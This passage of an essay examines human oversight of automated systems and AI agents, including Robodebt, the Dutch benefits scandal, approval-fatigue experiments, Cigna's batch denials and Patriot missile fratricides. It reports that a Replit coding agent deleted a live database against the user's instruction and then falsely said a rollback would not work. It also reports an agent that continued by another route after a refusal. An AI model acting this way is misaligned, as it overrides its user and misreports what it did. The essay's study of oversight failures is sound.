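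A reversible action can also become irreversible. On Monday the supplier can return the excess £43,200 in a minute. By Friday he may have used it to pay his own creditors, and in a month he may be bankrupt. Meanwhile, the overpayment may have emptied the company's account, so that wages bounced and an employee missed her rent, harm that the supplier's refund would not repair.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, for the safeguards they describe. Forty clearly described which tools an agent could use, and 37 how it recorded its actions. Only two clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action, and only one a way for people to challenge it. The systems may have safeguards that their makers don't publish, and a single researcher classified the documents. The gap is still large, though part of it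 arises because Shi and DiFranzo don't count an agent's second attempt at a task as recovery. Trying again doesn't retrieve an email or reinstate a booking. They point out that compensation may be the only remedy for a non-refundable ticket.

An incident in July 2025 shows both the value and the limits of snapshots. A coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent told him a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

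Lemkin reversed the deletion but never had a chance to refuse it. He might have given up on the data if he had believed the agent, so users need a restore method that they have tested themselves and that the agent can't tamper with. The rollback worked because the damage was inside the database. If the agent had emailed the 1,200 executives, no snapshot could have recalled the messages.

### Holding back the effect

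Other precautions delay some or all of an action's effects. In a staged release, a company sends a software update to 1 per cent of its customers and checks the results before going further. A reviewer who finds a fault can refuse the update for the other 99 per cent, though the first group has already received it. A cancellation period gives a buyer a set number of days to withdraw from a contract without the seller's consent. Delayed settlement goes furthest, because the money does not move until the delay ends.

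Suppose the company holds every payment for 24 hours, and the head of accounts reviews the queue at eight in the morning and eight in the evening. The agent queues the £48,000 payment at ten on Monday morning. She finds it that evening, with 14 hours left to stop it. If she misses it or skips that review, she has another chance at eight on Tuesday morning, two hours before the money leaves.

If payments were instant and everything else stayed the same, she would still find the error at the same time on Monday evening, but the supplier would have had the money for ten hours. If the agent had made the same mistake every hour since ten, it would have sent out ten wrong payments, worth £480,000. With the hold, all ten would still be in the queue, and she could cancel them together.

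No payment waits more than 12 hours for its first review, so the reviewer always has at least 12 hours left before it is sent. She can have much less time at the second review. A payment queued at 8:05 on Monday morning is sent at 8:05 on Tuesday, five minutes after she starts work, so she should review the oldest payments first or lengthen the hold.

A hold like this is a long veto window, so if she is ill for two days, every payment goes out. It also delays correct payments, which may be unacceptable for an emergency repair. A company that uses holds therefore needs an exception for urgent payments, and somebody has to guard against its misuse.

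### Robodebt

Two government benefit scandals show what can happen when an authority acts first and leaves people to object. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, matched records and did simple arithmetic. Neither scandal involved anything like a modern AI agent.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government averaged people's annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. She correctly reported earning nothing in the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, but the calculation would suggest that she had failed to report A$500 in each.

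She then had to prove otherwise, and if she didn't, the government claimed a debt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the claims went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people would have needed payslips several years old.

According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It deducted money from their benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts. Beach also refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt claim.

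The government was slow to correct the scheme despite early warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. After public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Ombudsman investigated. In April he concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The scheme continued until after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful.

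The government had refunded about A$708 million by the time of a first settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). That settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that ministers and officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission later found new evidence. In June 2026, nearly 11 years after the scheme began, Beach set aside the earlier orders and approved a further A$475 million.

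People could appeal throughout the scheme. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, so review found the error while the scheme was still running. But each ruling settled only one person's case. The department did not change its method or appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Neither of the two departments involved had a system for studying the rulings and passing significant ones to senior officials.

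Palmer could fairly reply that Robodebt shows what happens when officials ignore and mislead reviewers, and that better institutions would have stopped it sooner. For example, an agency could automatically suspend a type of decision after five successful appeals on the same ground. That would have helped, but few agencies seem close to doing anything like it. In 2024, after the royal commission, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that none had a public strategy for learning from tribunal cases. Some left the cases to their in-house lawyers, and lessons often didn't reach the officials who made the original decisions.

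### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the harm came mainly from a harsh rule that officials and courts applied for years. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and expected them to pay part of the cost themselves. If it found an error, such as a missing signature or a shortfall in the parents' share, it could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 and underpaid her own share by €300 could have to repay all of it.

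According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, the law did not require this "all or nothing" approach. In 2009 the state's own lawyer had advised that the authority could reduce an allowance in proportion and should judge each case on its merits. He thought the strict reading was also arguable, and the authority chose it.

It also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, before investigating them individually. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80 per cent of those affected had done something wrong, but they had no figures to support this. A statistical model picked some applications for manual checks, and the data-protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

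Parents whom the authority accused of malice or gross negligence had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments, which meant €417 a month for a €10,000 debt. Those who couldn't pay risked having their cars seized and their homes sold. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the poorest generally faced the highest demands because they had received larger allowances. Some of the affected parents' children went into care. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), an official report on these children by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, lists damaged relationships with their parents among the lasting effects.

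Parents had a right to object, but the authority explained its decisions poorly, took far too long to handle objections and did not have someone independent of the original official judge them. Parents who went to court faced the same "all or nothing" rule, which the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted until October 2019. The authority had sought those rulings and then treated them as proof that it had no choice.

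In August 2017, the national ombudsman identified serious injustice in a report on one group of 232 families. The next month, the responsible minister told parliament he had no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. His successor treated the case as isolated. The government did not suspend forced recovery in similar cases until November 2019, after pressure from parliament.

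Ombudsmen in both countries investigated in 2017. One was misled and the other was largely right, and in both countries the harm went on for more than two years. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that parliament, government and courts had all failed to protect people, and that the underlying patterns persisted.

### How few people appeal

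Even a fair and prompt appeals process helps only the people who use it. KFF, an American health-policy research group, found that insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied about one claim in five in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of those denials. Insurers reversed their decisions in 44 per cent of the appeals.

KFF found a higher appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval before treatment, where a wrong denial can delay care as well as cost money. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the denials, and insurers partly or fully overturned 81.7 per cent of those appealed.

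Out of 100 denials, then, about 12 led to an appeal and 10 to a changed decision. If the other 88 were wrong as often, another 72 people would have gone without something their insurer should have approved. The real number is probably lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but nobody can calculate it from the appeal figures. An organisation that treats a low appeal rate as evidence of good decisions makes the same mistake as one that counts a supervisor's interruptions without knowing how many were needed.

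People have many reasons not to appeal. The Federal Court of Australia noted that many people facing Robodebt claims were vulnerable and poorly equipped to understand or challenge them. Appeals are also slow. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australian tribunal cases against the agency that pays benefits took a median of 16 weeks, or eight fortnightly payments, from July 2023 to May 2024, while cases against the immigration department took 127 weeks.

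Some people affected by an AI agent's action may not know there is anything to appeal. Shi and DiFranzo describe a colleague or customer who can see that a record has changed but not that an agent changed it. Data-protection law grants a right to ask for human intervention in some cases, but that right doesn't help a person who never learns of the decision.

### What later review gives up

An organisation that reviews actions afterwards gives up the chance to refuse them. It accepts that each new kind of error will harm some people before anyone corrects it. How many depends on how fast the system works and how slowly the organisation learns. Robodebt affected, on average, about another 8,300 people each month it ran.

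Reviewing actions afterwards also changes who has to wait when the review is slow. A slow reviewer at an approval gate holds up the organisation's own work, but when review comes afterwards, the organisation may already have the money while the person who objects waits for it. The Dutch tax authority had a financial reason not to hurry, because it had received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

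Authorities can shift part of that cost back by putting debt recovery on hold. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency should not start or continue recovering a debt while it is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly allows it to. Some people who do owe money would then keep it for longer. The hold would protect a woman who disputes her A$500 a fortnight, but not one who is too ill or frightened to open the letter. To protect her, an official would have to check the claim before sending it.

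## Whether people who can refuse do so

An official who must check every debt claim before it goes out protects nobody if he signs them without reading them. The organisation may not notice, because careful and careless approvals look the same in the log.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people refuse a request they should refuse. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

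Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. The classifier behind Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had blocked.

Those figures also show that the testers would have added little as a second check. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands it caught. If both had needed to approve, the total stopped would have risen from 937 to 943. Nothing here suggests that people notice the dangers that software misses, although six cases give only a rough estimate, and people who saw only what the classifier had passed might have behaved differently.

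The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the natural explanation, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. In any case, fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers let most dangerous commands through even early in a session.

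The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. The project wasn't theirs, a deleted database would not have hurt them, and refusing could only slow them down. This difference probably matters a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias gave experts a task from their own work. The three other studies that did this found much weaker evidence of bias. Anthropic's testers fall between the crowd workers and the experts, since they had professional skills but no stake.

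Anthropic, which was testing its own product, reports how many dangerous commands each side caught but not how many harmless ones each would have blocked in the same sessions, so a tester who refused every command would have scored 100 per cent.

People did much better in the two smaller studies of approval prompts by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues.

| Study and arrangement | People | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused |
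|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, assembled evidence | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

A likely reason for the gap is how common the bad requests were. Someone who has refused three requests in ten minutes has good reason to read the next one. Anthropic's testers had seen only harmless prompts before the dangerous one arrived, and ordinary work is much more like that than like a session in which half the requests are bad. Among other differences, Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, while Anthropic's testers had to read commands.

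Some of Yan's participants may also have approved actions because they liked them. When the simulated assistant went beyond its task and rang the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people who had to approve every action allowed the call. Only 7 allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both actions as overreach because nobody had asked for them, but a user might be glad of the phone call.

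### What an approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it, because when most requests are harmless, the rate depends mainly on what the agent asks for. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5 per cent, and so would look more careless than the average user. Someone who approves 970 has refused 30, and those 30 may include all five harmful requests or none.

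Users of the same product reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that they still say no. A plan arrives before the work starts, in ordinary language, and the developer usually has an opinion about it, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts her in the middle of something else. But plans may also need changing more often than commands do, and rejecting a plan can mean asking for a better one. Measuring what share of bad commands people miss requires showing them commands already known to be bad, as Anthropic did.

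Many users have let agents act without asking them first. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents working with files and finds that the approval step contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

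*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. People who see that their refusals make no difference have little reason to keep refusing.

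### Why people accept what a machine proposes

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the head of accounts wrongly approves £48,000 because the agent proposed it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out, as when she doesn't check a faulty payment because the screen shows no warning beside it.

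Experts can miss problems that an automated system hasn't flagged, or follow its faulty prompts without cross-checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made these errors in around 55 per cent of cases, although the information they needed was available to check.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that medical experts sometimes gave up correct judgements after seeing an AI system's estimate. The experts first judged whether the share of tumour cells in a pathology sample was above or below 25 per cent. After seeing the estimate, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and giving up a correct judgement in 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments. The advice was right or agreed with the expert in many of the 560, so when wrong advice contradicted a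 correct judgement, experts must have followed it more than 7 per cent of the time. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Explaining an AI's advice may not help people reject it when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

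A related problem is anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. If the head of accounts reads "£48,000" on the screen before looking at a smudged invoice, she will tend to read the invoice as 48,000 too. This can happen even if she distrusts the agent. Approval fatigue doesn't depend on trust either, since a tired person may think poorly of the agent and still approve its actions.

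Skill declines more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A lawyer who has only reviewed AI-drafted contracts for two years may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out, and a newcomer who has never drafted one may not learn to notice it at all.

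Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi give a reason to doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. There is less evidence on loss of skill than on bias, because an experiment that lasts 20 minutes can't measure a loss that takes years. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from research that included interviews with 14 experts. As agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

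People can also check diligently and still miss the fault. The 36 participants in the main study for *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs while overseeing a coding agent, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although they found far more defects in some than in others. Telling such people to pay more attention would achieve little, because they need to know which check would reveal the fault.

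### When asking less often may catch more

If attention runs out, a gate that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan judged that 83 of them needed a person's approval or ought never to run. A guard program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer, who is also simulated. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed capacity. Beyond it,

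reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

and reliability never drops below 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews, but has only a 60 per cent chance of catching one at the 45th and a 20 per cent chance from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that pass at that setting | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
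|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the middle row, the reviewer sees 80 actions and the other 45, some of them dangerous, go ahead unseen. Even so, fewer dangerous actions pass overall, about 35 instead of 47, because the reviewer spends less attention on harmless requests and reaches more of the dangerous ones while still alert.

The simulation used no human reviewers, and its result depends on the assumption that reviewers become fatigued. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with real people to measure the actual fatigue curve. The labels are also uncertain. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in three different roles, it labeled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one.

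Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that reviewers catch less as they tire, but not Turan's starting point. Turan's fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, while Anthropic's fresh testers caught about 17 per cent. Suppose 100 dangerous actions are waiting. A tired reviewer who sees them all and catches 5 per cent stops 5. A fresher one who sees only the riskier half and catches 17 per cent stops 8 or 9. Asking less often still helps in this example, but more than 90 dangerous actions go through either way. Reducing the number of requests is worthwhile mainly where people can already recognise a bad one.

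### Approval in seconds

The clearest figures from outside the laboratory come from the American insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, its doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records seen by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with about 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes on each request.

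Cigna's PXDX system matched each patient's diagnosis against a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one recalled that signing 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica reported that when a member of Congress later wrote to the company, a spokesperson welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators and correct mistaken accounts of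 it.

If the records are accurate, doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per denial can't have based their decisions on the patients' medical histories, even though those histories were the reason for requiring a doctor. The denials may still have been right, since a simple list may reject many claims correctly.

The best-known military example is Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure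 that the target was a man. A later +972 Magazine article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes the 20-second checks to more than one officer.

If the error rate applied to all 37,000 people the system marked, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. Checking that a target is a man can't show whether he has more than a loose connection to a militant group. Spending an hour on that check instead of 20 seconds would not have caught more of these errors.

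+972 also shared the six anonymous accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The IDF, the Israeli military, denied to the newspaper that it used any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians. The IDF's response conflicts with the anonymous accounts over what Lavender was, but both could be true about the checks, because officers may skip an examination that their orders require. Neither the directives nor the six accounts show how often that happened.

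Less is known about how people approved the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported that Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting platform, had recommended the site. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October.

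The Chinese news outlet Ifeng (2026) summarises several causes that US officials have described in the press. The site had been military years earlier, but commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes the platform, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

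If this account is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning to mean the information was sound. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that doesn't establish what the person could see. Nobody has published how long that person spent on the target, so Minab isn't known to be a case of haste. Someone could have read everything in the main database carefully and still approved the strike, whereas a recent photograph of the site might have prevented it.

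### What the signature does for the organisation

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't perform the role these policies give them. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a tool that it would struggle to defend without human oversight, add an employee who signs off on the results, and tell the public that a person makes the final decision.

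Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. Few approval gates could pass this test today. Anthropic's experiment is the kind of evidence Green has in mind, and it counts against the ordinary permission prompt.

A reviewer who stops 14 of every 100 bad actions is better than none if everything else stays the same. But if the agency skips testing or accepts a riskier system because a person will check the output, the reviewer may prevent less harm than those decisions add.

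Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, makes a similar argument about targeting in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. An officer who receives a finished target profile has to approve or reject it without the context that the law requires her to weigh, yet her approval makes the attack look lawful and careful. Villar doesn't object to software that only displays the gathered information, because it leaves the officer to work out for herself who may be a lawful target.

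The signature also affects who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. She discusses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Accounts of both disasters focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had helped to mislead them.

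The head of accounts is in the same position if the company gives her 400 payments a day to approve. When the £48,000 goes out, the log will show her name and the time of her click, but not that she had 72 seconds for each payment or that somebody else had set that pace. Some operators have the information and the time and still don't look, and Elish's argument doesn't excuse them. Investigators should establish what the person could have seen and done before they decide who was at fault.

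### Ways to make refusal likelier

Most critics of procedural sign-off want to fix it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, lists more than 20 proposals for doing so. It draws on earlier research and reports no trials of its own, and the evidence for the proposals is uneven.

**Showing people fewer requests** is the most popular remedy, and Yan tested it. One group decided on all 18 actions and approved 40 per cent of the seven that overreached. Another group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had doubts about, including all seven, and approved 46 per cent of them. A third group, whose own rules cut the prompts to about 11, approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw. So fewer prompts did not make people more careful, though participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. However, the study took about 11 minutes, which is probably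 too short to tire anyone, so it can't show whether a shorter list would help people after hours of reviewing requests.

Showing people better evidence on the screen looks more promising. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, unsafe approvals fell from 55 per cent with a bare prompt to 43 per cent when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 33 per cent when it also included the user's original instructions and a full log. Organising the same facts around the consequence lowered the figure to 24 per cent, but this last drop could be due to chance. Participants also refused more harmless requests, 14 per cent instead of 8.

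A person can **record her own judgement first**, before she sees the machine's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, experiments have shown that this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate it, since the pathologists had also made their own estimate first. The head of accounts could type in the amount from the original invoice before the screen shows her the agent's figure. If she enters 4,800 and the agent has proposed 48,000, the software can stop the payment even if she is too tired to notice the difference. The method takes time, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that require it. It is also hard to use when there is no answer to write down beforehand, as with most of a coding agent's commands.

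**Planted errors.** A company can add known mistakes to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. Airport X-ray software similarly shows screeners weapons that aren't in the bag. Anthropic's experiment used this method once per person, only to measure vigilance. Regular planting might also improve vigilance, because a reviewer who sees a false invoice every day has a reason to keep looking. The software has to block planted payments even if a reviewer approves them.

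A few planted errors give the company only a rough estimate of how often she catches mistakes. If it plants one error a day for 20 days and she catches 10, her true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. If she catches only one, the company has a problem whatever the exact rate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that missed errors should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

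The company could rotate reviewers by replacing each one after 50 requests, or by moving her to work she does without the agent, which would also maintain her skills. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to try this, but Anthropic did not test whether changing reviewers brings the rate back up. Even if rotation worked, each new reviewer would start at 17 per cent unless something else had changed.

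**Protected dissent.** None of this helps much if refusing is bad for the person who refuses. Her authority to stop an action has to include protection for her even when the action turns out to have been harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that the reviewer should not benefit when the action goes ahead, and that employers should drop volume targets. None of the experiments described here varied the consequences for the person who refused, so they don't show how much difference such protection would make.

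Cigna, by contrast, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared their PXDX cases. A doctor who opened the files would have scored worse than her colleagues, even if she overturned only denials that were wrong.

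## Whether a refusal arrives in time and stops the system

A person can recognise a bad action, want to refuse it, and still fail to stop it because the action finishes first or the system continues despite the refusal. Missile crews and stockbrokers had both problems long before AI agents existed, and official investigators have explained in detail what went wrong.

### One minute to decide

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery classifies objects by radar and has two operating modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by a psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes both. Semi-automatic mode is an approval gate, because the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator halts it, so the operator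 has a veto window. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a battery's radar classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at the battery's crew, who had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply because the Tornado's equipment had a fault that the two men on board didn't know about. The battery fired and killed both men.

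Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado's crew. The British inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the aircraft had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

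The crew also could not see the wider picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. No one had loaded the codes for a second identification signal, which all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought a better view of the wider operation would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. US investigators found no negligence and said the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

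The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. When friendly flights so outnumber missiles, even a very accurate system can produce a high share of false alarms. If it detected all nine missiles and misidentified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, nearly a third of the total.

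*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that prewar tests showed the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that this information never reached operator training. Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries in the war hit friendly aircraft.

### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before a battery fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This check worked only if everyone remembered which order would allow a launcher to fire.

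On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

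The US military's public summary gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary said that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, that each report made the others more confident, and that the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts may describe the same order, because an instruction that makes a launcher fire looks like a decision to fire in the record. If Hawley is right, the officer had authority and some time, and did not intend to shoot, but he misunderstood what his control did.

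### How long people take to take over

Researchers have measured the delay more precisely in cars that drive themselves and then ask the driver to take over. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) tested 26 drivers in non-urgent situations in a simulator. The median driver took about four and a half seconds to resume control after monitoring the car and about six after reading a magazine. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 190 metres in six seconds and more than 800 in 26, so a handover designed for the median driver would give the slowest drivers far too little time.

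People respond faster in emergencies. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, many of which involved urgent situations, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took a mean of about 2.7 seconds to take over from an automated car. But a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet be driving well. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A supervisor who takes over an agent's half-finished task probably faces a similar but longer delay, because she has to find out what the agent has already done.

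### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, had much longer than a minute to stop a faulty program. In 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The program, a router, split customers' orders into smaller orders for the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, explains how the router went wrong.

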